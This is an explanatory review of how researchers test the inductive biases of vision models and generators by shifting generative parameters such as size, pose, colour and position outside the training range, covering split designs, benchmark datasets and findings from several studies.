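# Testing the Inductive Biases of Vision Models with Novel Objects, Unusual Poses and Parameters Outside the Training Range

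## What is inductive bias, and why test it outside the training distribution?

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its training data equally well. The idea comes from machine learning but applies to anything that learns from examples, including people and animals. It matters a good deal for perceptual models, which judge what is in images or video, or generate images from descriptions. Examples include a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs and one that draws a cat on request. These models learn from a finite set of images and then have to handle new ones. The training images only partly determine how a model does this, and its inductive bias determines the rest.

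To study inductive bias, researchers need to describe how new images differ from the training images. They usually use generative parameters, the variables that control a stimulus's appearance, such as shape, colour, size, position and pose (an object's three-dimensional orientation relative to the camera). Many papers call these "factors of variation". The training distribution is the range, combinations and frequencies of parameter values in the data a model learned from. A test item is out-of-distribution if its values, or its combination of values, were absent or very rare in that data.

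Most testing in machine learning uses data from the training distribution. Developers shuffle a collection of images, train a model on most of them and test it on the rest. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training images, but not which rule it has learned.

### Many rules fit the same images

Suppose every picture in a training set is either a small red circle labelled A or a large blue square labelled B. A network can label them all correctly by using colour, shape or size alone. Held-out pictures of the same two kinds do not show which rule the network uses, because all three rules score 100% on them, however many there are.

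Many rules besides the obvious ones based on colour, shape or size also fit the training data. Two colours, two shapes and two sizes make eight kinds of picture, and the training set labels only two of them. Each of the other six could be A or B, so 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 rules fit the training data. These rules split evenly on whether a large red circle is A or B. More generally, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell concluded in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner with no preference beyond consistency with its examples has no basis for labelling anything new.

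According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning algorithm beats another when performance is averaged over every function that could have generated the data. In the toy case, any learner gets an average of three of the six unseen kinds right across all 64 rules. A learner can therefore do better than average on some functions only by doing worse on others. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) builds on this theorem to define a learner's inductive bias as the functions it tends to pick from limited data.

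Pictures from outside the training distribution can show which functions those are. Two are enough to separate the three simple rules:

| Rule | Small red circle (training) | Large blue square (training) | Large red circle (test) | Small red square (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | A | B | A | A |
| Shape | A | B | A | B |
| Size | A | B | B | A |

The answers B and B would exclude all three rules but fit a network that labels only small red circles A. The answers A and A would not be conclusive evidence for the colour rule, because a network that gives A to anything sharing at least two properties with the small red circles would answer the same way. Another picture, such as a small blue circle, would distinguish those two rules. Each answer halves the number of possible rules, from 64 to 32 to 16, and the tester learns only about the alternatives that the chosen pictures distinguish.

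The same ambiguity arises in real networks. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons, which were also smaller, at the top left or bottom right. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or a count of white pixels. It did well on similar new images, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted category. It had learned to classify by location, whereas a person would normally have used shape.

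Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran essentially a larger version of the circles-and-squares experiment. Their training images were simple drawn shapes in which colour, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on all combinations of these cues and scored each network separately for each cue, counting an answer as correct if it matched the label that cue alone would give. Each cue had three values, so a network that followed one cue perfectly would score 100% for that cue and 33.3%, or chance, for every other. Three different architectures all followed colour far more than any other cue, scoring near 100% for it across ten random initialisations. Two of the three scored at chance for every other cue. When the experimenters left colour out, the networks followed scale instead.

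The same study also showed a limit of testing a fixed list of rules. On photographs of faces, where age, gender and ethnicity predicted the label equally well, the networks relied most on ethnicity. But none of the three fully accounted for their perfect score on images like the training ones, so the networks were apparently also using something that nobody had labelled.

### Where the bias comes from

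If shape and background predict the labels equally well, the data lack the information to favour either (*Evading the Simplicity Bias*, 2021), so any preference must come from the learner. That preference could have several sources within the learner.

One source of inductive bias is the architecture, the fixed plan of a network's units and connections. The stars-and-moons network was fully connected, so it could attach separate weights to each location. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut, because it scans the same small filters across the whole image. Another source is the objective, the quantity to be minimised in training. The usual objective for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found one simple predictor, which leaves other useful evidence unused. A third is the optimiser, the procedure that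 adjusts the weights in steps. Large steps favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small steps make it easier to learn complex patterns and memorise examples.

Researchers disagree about how much each of these contributes. Geirhos and colleagues listed the standard optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, as a source of the preference for simple functions. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, attributed more of it to architecture. They joined a handwritten digit and a small photograph into one image, with both halves predicting the label. A plain network relied on the digit, and when only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was 10%, which is chance. They then searched for new activation functions (the simple operation that each unit performs on its input), tuning one to favour the photograph and another to favour the digit.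 Changing only the activation function shifted the network's reliance towards either half.

This is good evidence that the optimiser alone does not determine the outcome. It also fits a finding by Scimeca and colleagues that the possible weight settings that rely on a preferred cue far outnumber those that rely on other cues. But Teney and colleagues used small networks, and with enough training these gradually returned to relying mainly on the simpler features, so the course of training also has some influence.

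Earlier training is the remaining source of inductive bias, but only one of the term's two senses includes it. In the narrow sense, inductive bias comes from the architecture, objective and optimiser, which are set before the learner sees any data. The wide sense also includes whatever a model has picked up from previous data. For example, a network might train on a billion web photographs and then learn the circles-and-squares task. In the wide sense, the learner is the pretrained network, and a habit of ignoring colour is part of its bias wherever the habit came from. In the narrow sense, the learner is the untrained network, and the photographs are just more training data. Geirhos and colleagues go further than most and count training data as a component of the bias, which they attribute to a model and dataset together.

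Vafa and colleagues use the wide sense, and one of their experiments shows why it is useful. They trained a model to predict the positions of planets, and it was accurate even for solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. A model with a bias towards Newtonian mechanics should have generalised easily from these examples. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the sample of data used. The model's accuracy on the original task was little guide to how it would generalise on a new one.

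A test of a trained model measures bias in the wide sense. To measure it in the narrow sense, an experimenter has to hold the data fixed and change the learner, as Teney and colleagues did when they varied the activation function.

### Changing the world that generates the images

In *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021) turned this reasoning into a general proposal for studying vision. They reviewed what psychologists know about how people see objects and how much of it neural networks reproduced, and they called for tasks that psychologists and neural network researchers could share. They define a task as a computer-simulated environment with which a person, an animal or a model interacts. Because a program generates the environment, the experimenter can control its parameters and produce as many new stimuli as the study needs.

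The proposal is to train a model on one setting of this "task-generative world" and test it with parameters that differ from the training distribution. The new values may lie between trained ones (interpolation), beyond them (extrapolation) or in unseen combinations (composition). For object vision, Peters and Kriegeskorte suggest two main kinds of probe. One is a novel object, such as a computer-generated 3D model, whose shape neither the person nor the network has seen. The other is a familiar object in a new pose or context, as in ObjectNet, a set of photographs that varies background, rotation and viewpoint. They count evolution as well as individual learning as part of a person's training, which makes it much harder to say what lies outside a person's training distribution than outside a network's.

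They also want benchmarks to record where people and models succeed and fail, since two systems with the same average score may make different mistakes. And they allow tests with no correct answer. For example, if an object slides behind a screen and something of a different colour emerges on the far side at the right moment, people tend to see one object that has changed. The display doesn't establish that this is correct, but the response reveals an assumption that objects are more likely to change than to vanish and be replaced.

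Geirhos and colleagues ask that a good out-of-distribution test have a well-defined intended solution and that most current models struggle with it. These conditions make sense for a benchmark meant to drive improvement, but they are too strict for measuring bias. In the toy example, a large red circle has no correct label, yet the label a model chooses still tells us about its bias. A test chosen because models struggle with it is also weak evidence of how often they fail in general.

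### An early case: Breakout with a moved paddle

Peters and Kriegeskorte cite one such test that used Breakout, a video game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) compared two kinds of game-playing agent on altered versions of the game. A3C, then a leading method, uses the score to train a neural network that chooses actions from the screen. A Schema Network learns short cause-and-effect rules about objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick, and plans by working backward from a target reward.

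Neither agent received any training on the altered games. In one, the paddle sat a few pixels higher than before. In another, a wall stood in the middle of the screen and the agent had to aim around it. A third had a block of bricks that reappeared somewhere else after each hit, and a fourth had three balls to keep in the air and no bricks. The average scores per episode were:

| Agent | Moved paddle | Middle wall | Moving target | Three balls |
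|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, images only | 0.60 | 9.55 | 6.83 | −39.35 |
| A3C, images and object information | 11.10 | 8.00 | 6.88 | −17.52 |
| Schema Network | 41.42 | 35.22 | 21.38 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network scored 36.33 on standard Breakout, so the moved paddle and the wall had essentially no effect on its score. Kansky and colleagues concluded that A3C had not learned how actions control the paddle and how the paddle controls the ball.

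That may well be right, but the comparison is weaker than the table suggests. The study gives no score for A3C on standard Breakout, so we can't calculate how far its score dropped or be sure it had mastered the original game after only 200,000 frames of training. The Schema Networks trained for half as many frames, on a smaller version of the game. The A3C figures average the best two of five training runs, which favours A3C, while the Schema Network figures average all five. The Schema Networks also received the scene already divided into objects. A second version of A3C got similar information as extra image layers, which helped with the moved paddle but not with the wall.

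In a further, better-matched test, both agents trained until their performance levelled off on a game in which some brick colours earned points and others lost them. They were then tested with the good bricks in one half of the screen and the bad bricks in the other. The Schema Network averaged 5.77 and the better A3C agent 1.55, a gap smaller than the spread of either agent's scores.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) later supplied the missing baseline in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They tested agents trained on 200 million frames on both the original Atari games and altered ones. Most of the alterations made the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one version stops the cars. About 130 people also played, and their scores rose clearly on 13 of 15 selected games. IMPALA, the best of the deep learning agents,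 lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, and the others did worse.

In Pong, for example, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so during training its height predicts the ball's height. Agents learned to rely on the opponent's paddle, and they played worse when the experimenters hid it or made it stand still. A rule based on the ball and a rule based on the opponent's paddle had both fitted the training game, much as colour and shape both fit the circles and squares.

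The 15 games are not a fair sample, since Blüml and colleagues picked variations on which most agents did badly and people seemed likely to cope. On a broader set of about 30 variations, every type of agent still scored worse than on the original games, though IMPALA stayed above the human reference score on average. The results also suggest that giving agents a screen already divided into objects, as was done for the Schema Networks, may not be enough. Changes of colour did not affect agents that first turn the screen into a list of objects, and one type lost less than 30% of its score on 9 of the 15 games. But most of the object-based agents' scores still fell sharply when the changes affected how the game worked.

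## How is a shifted test built from the parameters that generate the images?

A shifted test of an image model changes one setting of the program that generates the images and leaves the rest alone, as moving the paddle did in Breakout. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes image generation as x = g(y), where y is a list of parameter values, g is the renderer that turns them into a picture, and x is the picture. In a drawing program, y might be (heart, large, upright, top left) and x the grid of pixels on the screen.

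The values of y come from one probability distribution in training, p<sub>train</sub>(y), and from another in testing, p<sub>test</sub>(y), while g stays fixed. Schott and colleagues use distributions that do not overlap, so no list of values can occur in both.

A model that recognises images has to infer y from x. If it has learned the true inverse of g, a new distribution of y should make no difference, because the relation between parameters and pixels is unchanged. If it has learned a rule that matches the inverse only on the training images, its errors help to identify that rule. An image generator instead receives y and has to produce the image that g would produce.

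A model can recover the parameters from an image only if different parameter values always give different images, and some popular datasets don't meet this condition. A square rotated by 90° looks the same as an unrotated one, so no model can tell the two angles apart, and confusing them is not evidence of bias. When Schott and colleagues limited rotations to less than 90°, most models became almost perfect on ordinary test images but still did worse on shifted ones.

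### Four kinds of split

The images all show hearts, which vary in size and vertical position. Each square of a grid represents one combination of the two, with size increasing from left to right and vertical position from bottom to top.

A random split scatters test squares across the whole sheet, so almost every row and column keeps some training squares. This ordinary kind of test is the baseline. An interpolation split removes whole columns from the middle of the sheet, so the model trains on small and large hearts and is tested on medium ones. An extrapolation split removes the columns at the right-hand edge, so the model trains on hearts up to medium size and is tested on large ones. A composition split removes a block from the top right-hand corner. Training still includes large hearts and hearts near the top of the image, but no large hearts near the top.

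The same definitions work for image generators, as in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* by Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026). The paper's diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in small steps, were trained from scratch on circles whose radius was a whole number of pixels from 5 to 20. Asking for a radius of 12.5 pixels tests interpolation, and asking for 25 tests extrapolation. A composition test might ask for a colour and a shape that never occurred together in training.

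Not every split makes sense for every parameter. Shapes have no natural order, so no shape lies between a cube and a cone or beyond them. For angles, whether a split tests interpolation or extrapolation depends on how the angle is represented. Sethi and colleagues trained on arrows pointing anywhere from 45° to 315° and called the remaining angles extrapolation. On a circle, the remaining angles lie between trained ones, which looks more like interpolation. But the model receives each angle as a sine and a cosine, and the remaining angles have higher cosines than any in training, which fits the name extrapolation.

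The scoring rule also matters near the edge of the training range. Sethi and colleagues count a circle as correct if its overlap with the requested circle is at least 90% of the area the two cover together. A generator that could draw nothing larger than radius 20 would still pass on a request for radius 21, scoring about 91%. They therefore compare each model with a baseline that always gives the nearest training value.

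Withholding values of several parameters at once quickly shrinks the training set. For their extrapolation split of dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes, Schott and colleagues withheld the top 2 of 6 scales, the last 8 of 40 orientations and the last 7 of 32 positions on each axis. An image goes into the test set if even one of its values is withheld. The training share is therefore 4/6 × 32/40 × 25/32 × 25/32, or about 33%. The paper's table of split sizes swaps the training and test percentages. The random split has about the same training share, so having fewer training images does not alone explain a performance gap between the two splits.

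The choice of training images can also correlate parameters that the renderer sets independently. Schott and colleagues illustrate composition with a training set of small hearts and large squares and a test set of large hearts and small squares. In that training set, size and shape are perfectly correlated. Holding out only one corner of a larger grid of parameter values leaves a much weaker correlation.

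### How much of a combination is new?

Composition tests vary a lot in difficulty. Suppose a model has to name the size, colour and shape of a large blue cube. The training set might contain large blue cones, large red cubes and small blue cubes, so that every pair of these properties is familiar. Or it might contain large objects, blue objects and cubes, but no object with two of these properties. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* that earlier studies used the same name for both kinds of test.

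They propose a compositional similarity index, c, to tell such tests apart. Each test image is matched with the training image that shares the most parameter values with it, and c is the lowest number of shared values that the split allows. With n parameters, c = 0 means extrapolation, because some test images share no value with any training image. An index from 1 to n − 1 means composition, and c = n means an ordinary test. Only the parameters the model has to report count towards c, so the colour of the wall behind the cube may vary freely.

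The index matters because a model can pass an easy composition test without having separated the properties. For example, a network might have a single internal code for "large cube" rather than one for "large" and one for "cube". It could still pass at c = 2, because the training set included large cubes of other colours. At c = 1, the training set had no large cubes, so the network would have no code for them.

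To make a split with a chosen c, Camposampiero and colleagues start with every image in the training set and cut out blocks. They call these orthotopes, which are boxes with any number of dimensions. Their algorithm has six lines:

1. Take the images, the parameters that the model has to report, and a value of c.
2. List every group of c + 1 parameters. (The comment beside this line in the published pseudo-code says c, but the line itself says c + 1, which is correct.)
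3. Go through these groups one at a time.
4. Look only at the parameters in the current group and ignore the others.
5. Remove an image from the training set if all its values for that group fall in the withheld range, which begins at a set threshold for each parameter.
6. After the last group, return the remaining images for training and the removed ones for testing.

For example, three parameters with values from 1 to 4 give 64 combinations. If the values to withhold are the "high" ones, 3 and 4, then at c = 2 the algorithm removes only the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations in which every value is high, because the only group contains all three parameters. At c = 1 the groups are the three pairs of parameters, so the algorithm removes every combination with at least two high values. At c = 0 each parameter is its own group, so it removes every combination with at least one high value.

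| High values in the combination | Number of combinations | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | training | training | training |
| One | 24 | training | training | test |
| Two | 24 | training | test | test |
| Three | 8 | test | test | test |
| **Training / test** | **64** | **56 / 8** | **32 / 32** | **8 / 56** |

The 32 test combinations at c = 1 are not equally far from training, and a single average over the test set hides these differences. The combination (4, 4, 4) shares only one value with its closest training combinations, such as (4, 1, 1), but 24 of the 32 share two values with theirs, the same count as at c = 2. These 24 are still probably harder than the c = 2 items, because they include a pair of values that never occurs together in training.

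The training set in this example also shrinks from 56 combinations to 8, which could lower accuracy by itself. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore moved the thresholds for each c, aiming for about 60% of the images in training and 40% in the test. On Shapes3D, which shows coloured objects in a room, the withheld range includes eight of the ten floor colours at c = 4 but only three at c = 1. At c = 0, 60% is out of reach, because withholding even one value of each of the five reported parameters leaves 48% of Shapes3D for training.

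Accuracy mostly fell as c fell, and every model failed at c = 0. An ordinary classifier is almost certain to fail there, because it has a separate output for each value and training includes no example for which the output for a withheld value is correct. A model that estimates a number, as those of Schott and colleagues do, can in principle give an answer beyond the trained range.

Fixing c does not determine the size, number or position of the blocks. In the composition split that Schott and colleagues made from dSprites, about 74% of the images are in the test set, yet each test image differs from some training image in only one value. Position matters for parameters with a natural order, such as size, but not for unordered ones, such as shape. With ordered parameters, a model that interpolates well might succeed on a block in the middle, whereas a block in the corner combines extreme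 values.

An older method withholds one pair of parameters at a time and trains a new model for each pair. Six parameters form 15 pairs, so this method would need 15 training runs, while the orthotopic method needs one. The two methods ranked types of model similarly, but average accuracy was 11.6 points lower with the orthotopic method, which removed about 40% of the images rather than 10%.

A result on one split might also depend on which combinations happened to be missing. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, set a stricter standard, under which a model should generalise from every training set that meets a stated rule. One of their rules allows very small training sets, with one starting combination and, for each property, one variant that differs only in that property. For the circles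 and squares, such a set could contain a small red circle, a large red circle, a small blue circle and a small red square. The test would include the other four combinations, and the model would have to name the size, colour and shape in each picture.

### Where the images come from

Many of these studies use public datasets that contain every combination of their parameters, so an experimenter can make a split just by choosing images. Three of the most common are:

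| Dataset | Images | Parameters (number of values) |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 black-and-white drawings | Shape (3), scale (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) |
| Shapes3D | 480,000 renderings of an object in a room | Floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), size (8), shape (4), viewing angle (15) |
| MPI3D | 1,036,800 photographs of an object on a robot arm | Colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two arm joints (40 each) |

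CLEVR, another common source, contains more polished renderings of solid objects that vary in material as well as shape, size and colour. Its makers designed it for questions that require reasoning about a scene.

MPI3D is unusual because its images are photographs. For *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues mounted 3D-printed objects on a robot arm inside a closed box with black walls. Three cameras recorded each position of the arm, and a turntable changed the background colour. The team also rendered the whole dataset twice, once crudely and once so realistically that the images are hard to tell from the photographs. All three versions use the same parameters, so comparing them shows the effect of realism.

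For everyday objects, researchers usually use 3D graphics software. *PUG* (2023) renders its images in Unreal Engine, a video game engine. One of its datasets covers every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. Another dataset has many more kinds of object but varies only one parameter at a time, which greatly reduces the rendering needed but can't show how parameters interact.

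The effect of one parameter can depend on another. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool, built on the 3D program Blender, that lets a user vary pose, zoom, background, texture and other properties together. A standard photo classifier usually recognised an orange at double zoom, but failed at the same zoom against one sunlit mountain background. Testing zoom and background separately could have missed this failure.

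When researchers train a model on part of a small dataset such as Shapes3D, they know exactly which parameter values were missing. Tests of ready-made models like this classifier are weaker because nobody has a list of parameter values for the photographs the model learned from. A tester can only assume that upside-down teapots, say, were rare. Sethi and colleagues make a similar complaint about tests of commercial-scale image generators. They argue that one can't separate generalisation from the retrieval of familiar patterns without knowing the training data.

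### Known causes and realistic images

The main advantage of controlling the parameters is knowing what caused a failure. *PUG* gives the example of a model that recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum. In ordinary photographs the elephant would differ too, but here the animal, its size, its texture and the camera angle are identical, so the change of background must be responsible.

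Changing a single parameter can still change several things at once. In 3DB, changing the background also changes the lighting on the object. When Leclerc and colleagues placed a coffee mug in 408 surroundings, the classifier did best against skies and fields and worst in indoor and city scenes, although mugs are more common indoors. Accuracy was lower against backgrounds with more visible edges, which suggests that clutter contributed to the errors. Confirming this would require varying clutter separately from lighting and type of place.

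Natural shifts make it much harder to tell why accuracy fell. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets from real applications and describes each shift as a change in the mixture of "domains", such as hospitals, countries or cameras. The test domains may be entirely new, or they may be the training domains in different proportions. One dataset has about 203,000 wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras, and its test photographs come from cameras not used in training. Photographs from a new camera differ in light, colours, viewing angle, background, vegetation and mix of animals. If accuracy falls, a researcher can't tell from the camera's identity which of these differences was responsible.

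Such a test does measure the problem that an ecologist with a new camera faces. Koh and colleagues warn that success on a controlled shift may not carry over to natural shifts, because models that tolerate artificially corrupted images can still fail on photographs from another dataset. But their own collection doesn't show how often natural shifts cause trouble, because they included only shifts that substantially lowered performance.

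A classifier can also fail on a rendering because the object looks unrealistic. Leclerc and colleagues' classifier recognised a rendered bowl in an easy pose on a white background only 17.5% of the time, against 84% for photographs of bowls. Without testing the easy pose, a tester might blame an unusual pose for errors that came from the 3D model. To see whether their results held for real objects, Leclerc and colleagues chose ten renderings of each of several objects, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, and recreated them in a real room. The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Agreement was lower for metallic objects such as a hammer and a drill. The overall agreement is encouraging, but the comparison covered only one classifier and one carefully modelled room.

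Gondal and colleagues used MPI3D to test methods that learn, without labels, to represent each parameter separately. Models trained on renderings did poorly on the photographs, but the renderings were useful for choosing a method. The method and settings that did best on the realistic renderings beat a random choice on the photographs 72% of the time, and those that did best on the crude renderings did so 78% of the time.

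Schott and colleagues instead trained and tested each model on a single version of MPI3D, and found similar results for photographs and renderings. They suspect that MPI3D is harder than Shapes3D because of what the images show, not because they are photographs. The arm turns objects in three dimensions and hides parts of them, whereas in Shapes3D the floor, wall and object stay in much the same place, so a model can identify several colours from fixed spots in the image.

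## Do networks carry a rule beyond the range they were trained on?

Networks usually apply a rule correctly only a short way beyond the range they were trained on, though they tend to cope with unseen values that lie between closely spaced training values. The clearest evidence comes from networks trained from scratch.

### Reading parameter values from images

In 2021, Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches. Ten approaches trained a network from scratch to predict an image's parameters, with architectures ranging from a plain fully connected network to convolutional ones, some with rotational symmetry built in. Three started from networks already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the other four, one network learned to summarise each image in a few numbers without access to the parameter values, and a small second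 network then learned to turn the summary into those values. The datasets were dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D and the team's own CelebGlow, which contains 216,000 computer-generated portraits that vary in smile, age and hair colour.

The score for each parameter was

R² = 1 − MSE / σ²

where MSE is the mean squared error on the test images and σ² is the parameter's variance over the whole dataset. A perfect model scores 1, or 100%. A model that always guesses the dataset's average scores about 0 on a random split, and larger errors give negative scores. These are the average scores for four of the networks, as percentages (ResNet-50 is a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers):

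| Network | Shapes3D: random | Shapes3D: interpolation | Shapes3D: extrapolation | MPI3D: random | MPI3D: interpolation | MPI3D: extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100.0 | 98.5 | 40.3 | 97.0 | −37.5 | −37.5 |
| Small convolutional | 100.0 | 97.3 | 48.9 | 99.8 | 26.3 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 100.0 | 99.3 | 46.1 | 99.8 | 43.6 | 54.1 |

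On Shapes3D the networks interpolated well but extrapolated poorly, and on MPI3D they did both poorly. Pretraining on photographs helped ResNet-50 extrapolate on MPI3D but not on Shapes3D. The four approaches that first summarized the image all scored below 0 for extrapolation on MPI3D. Their small second network scored above 99% on every split when it received the true parameter values instead of the summary, so the difficulty was in turning pixels into a usable summary.

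To locate the errors, Schott and colleagues looked at test images with only one parameter outside its training values, such as a heart larger than any in training but in a familiar position. Scores for the shifted parameter fell sharply. Scores for the familiar parameters stayed close to those on a random split, although they varied much more. An unfamiliar size therefore did not generally stop a network from predicting the position accurately.

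The models also made similar mistakes. On dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, the correlation between any two models' answers for the shifted parameters was at least 0.57, but their correlation with the true values was −0.48 or lower. Models with the same architecture usually gave the most similar answers. On CelebGlow, some models' answers instead had a weak positive correlation with the true values.

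To describe the shared mistake, Schott and colleagues calculated a ratio for each answer:

r = |answer − training mean| / |true value − training mean|

In dSprites, the extrapolation split keeps horizontal positions 0 to 24 for training, with a mean of 12. The ratio r is the predicted position's distance from that mean divided by the true position's distance from it. If the true position is 30 and the network predicts 21, then r = 9/18 = 0.5. Most values of r fell between 0 and 1, so most predictions were closer to the training mean than the true positions were. Schott and colleagues concluded that the networks regress towards the mean of the training set.

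An r below 1 could also mean that a network simply gives the nearest training value. In the same example, a network that output 24 would have an r of 0.67. But the R² scores suggest that many networks did worse than this. On Shapes3D, a network that gave the nearest training value for every shifted parameter and got everything else right would score about 90% for extrapolation, while the best of the 17 approaches scored 68%.

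Part of the shortfall may come from how the datasets number their values. Shapes3D numbers its ten colours around the colour wheel, from red at 0 to pink at 9, and the extrapolation split withholds the last two, purple and pink. These look like mixtures of the blue at 7 and the red at 0. A network that interpolates around the wheel, blending what it learned about blue and red, will give a number somewhere in the middle, which can be mistaken for regression to the mean. In MPI3D, object colours such as red, blue and brown have no natural order, so no rule could predict the number of a missing one. Size and position have neither problem, so they are better tests of whether a network has learned a rule.

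### Drawing sizes, positions, angles and counts

Sethi and colleagues reported such tests of image generators in 2026. Their Visual Generative Lab trains small diffusion models from scratch on simple drawings of 64 by 64 pixels, with 10,000 training images for each skill. The model receives the requested value as a number, and a program measures what it draws. A circle's centre must be within 2 pixels of the requested position, an arrow must be within 5° of the requested angle, and a count must be exactly right. Size is judged by the overlap rule described earlier. The accuracies below are averaged over three training runs, or ten for rotation, with 20 drawings per requested value. The last column shows the score of a rule that always gives the nearest training value.

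| Skill | Training range | Values beyond it | Accuracy on trained values | Accuracy between them | Accuracy beyond the range | Nearest-value rule beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Radius 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 100% | 96.8% | 51.5% | 7.1% |
| Position | A square 36 pixels wide | At least 4 pixels outside the square | 100% | 97.4% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | All other whole degrees | 100% | 100% | 68.0% | 11.2% |
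| Count | 2 to 7 circles | 0, 1, 8 and 9 circles | 100% | Not applicable | 52.5% | 0% |

Only the size scores give real evidence of interpolation. Training positions and angles were so closely spaced that the nearest-value rule would also score 100% between them, but it would score only about 70% for size.

Beyond the training range, the models beat the nearest-value rule on all four skills, so they learned something that extends past their training data. For size, every run usually succeeded up to radius 24 and failed from radius 27. These limits moved with the training data. A model trained on radii from 9 to 16 succeeded from 5 to 18, and one trained on 11 to 26 succeeded from 7 to at least 32. Success therefore depended on distance from the training range rather than on a fixed limit to the sizes a model could draw. Further outside the range, large circles became squarish, and circles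 meant to be far from the centre of the picture were drawn too close to it.

The four extrapolation scores are not directly comparable, because the tests went different distances beyond training. For values outside the training range by no more than one-sixth of its width, accuracy was 100% for size, 68.0% for rotation and 29.7% for position, although rotation's overall score was higher than size's. Counts can't be included in this comparison because even the nearest untrained ones, 1 and 8, are one-fifth of the range away.

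The average for rotation also hides large differences between runs. All ten runs used the same images and architecture, and each had an average error of about 0.3° on trained angles. Beyond the training range, four runs had average errors below 2°, three had errors of 8° to 15°, and three had errors above 40°. The study shows drawings from one of the three worst runs, which produced X-shaped blobs instead of arrows near 0°, the angle furthest from training. Results for count also varied a lot, and one of the three count runs failed on every new count except 0.

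When a model controlled several properties at once, an unfamiliar value for one property usually reduced accuracy only on that property, much as Schott and colleagues had found. Position was the exception. In a model for size and position, asking for an unfamiliar position reduced accuracy on familiar sizes from nearly 100% to 8.9%. In a four-property model, it also reduced accuracy on shape, but accuracy on colour stayed at 100%.

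### What models fall back on

A forerunner of this work, *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2018), tested generators that take no request and produce pictures like those in training. It used two types that were standard before diffusion models, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. When every training picture had six dots, the generated ones had four to nine. When the training discs were either 30% or 40% red, the most common output was about 35% red, a value absent from the training pictures. When they were either 30% or 90% red, the output stayed in two separate groups. These generators therefore blended nearby training values but not distant ones.

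The same contrast appears in video. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on simulated balls that roll, collide or fall. For rolling balls, the model receives three frames of a ball moving at constant speed and has to generate the rest. Those frames are enough to determine the correct continuation, because the ball keeps moving in the same way.

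In one experiment, the training videos showed balls moving at speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4.0. Given a ball at a speed between these ranges, the model tended to slow it down or speed it up towards one of them. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the model maintained most of the speeds missing from training. In collisions, which depend on the speeds of two balls, the model did well on withheld combinations surrounded by trained ones and badly on those outside them.

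The models did much worse outside their training range. They were trained on speeds from 1 to 4 and tested on slower and faster balls, as well as on balls of unfamiliar sizes. For constant motion, the largest of the main models had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range and 0.427 outside it. Measuring speed in the real videos gives an error of 0.010. Increasing the number of training videos from 30,000 to 3 million, or the number of weights from 22 million to 310 million, did not consistently improve results outside the range.

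Kang and colleagues argue that the models imitate the closest training case instead of learning the law of motion. They trained one model only on videos of fast balls moving right and another on the same videos plus their mirror images, then showed both models a slow ball moving right. The first model tended to speed the ball up. The second sometimes made it turn around, though no ball did so in the training videos. This is good evidence of imitation, but the closest case can't simply be the one with the closest velocity, because a slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a fast ball moving right than to any fast ball moving left. A slow ball hardly moves in three frames, so its direction may have little effect on which training case the model matches.

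A further set of experiments looked at which properties the model keeps when no training example matches them all. One training set contained red balls and blue squares. When shown a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square, and it turned a red square into a red ball. It kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 tests. Kang and colleagues compared colour, size, speed and shape in pairs like this and found the following order:

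colour > size > speed > shape

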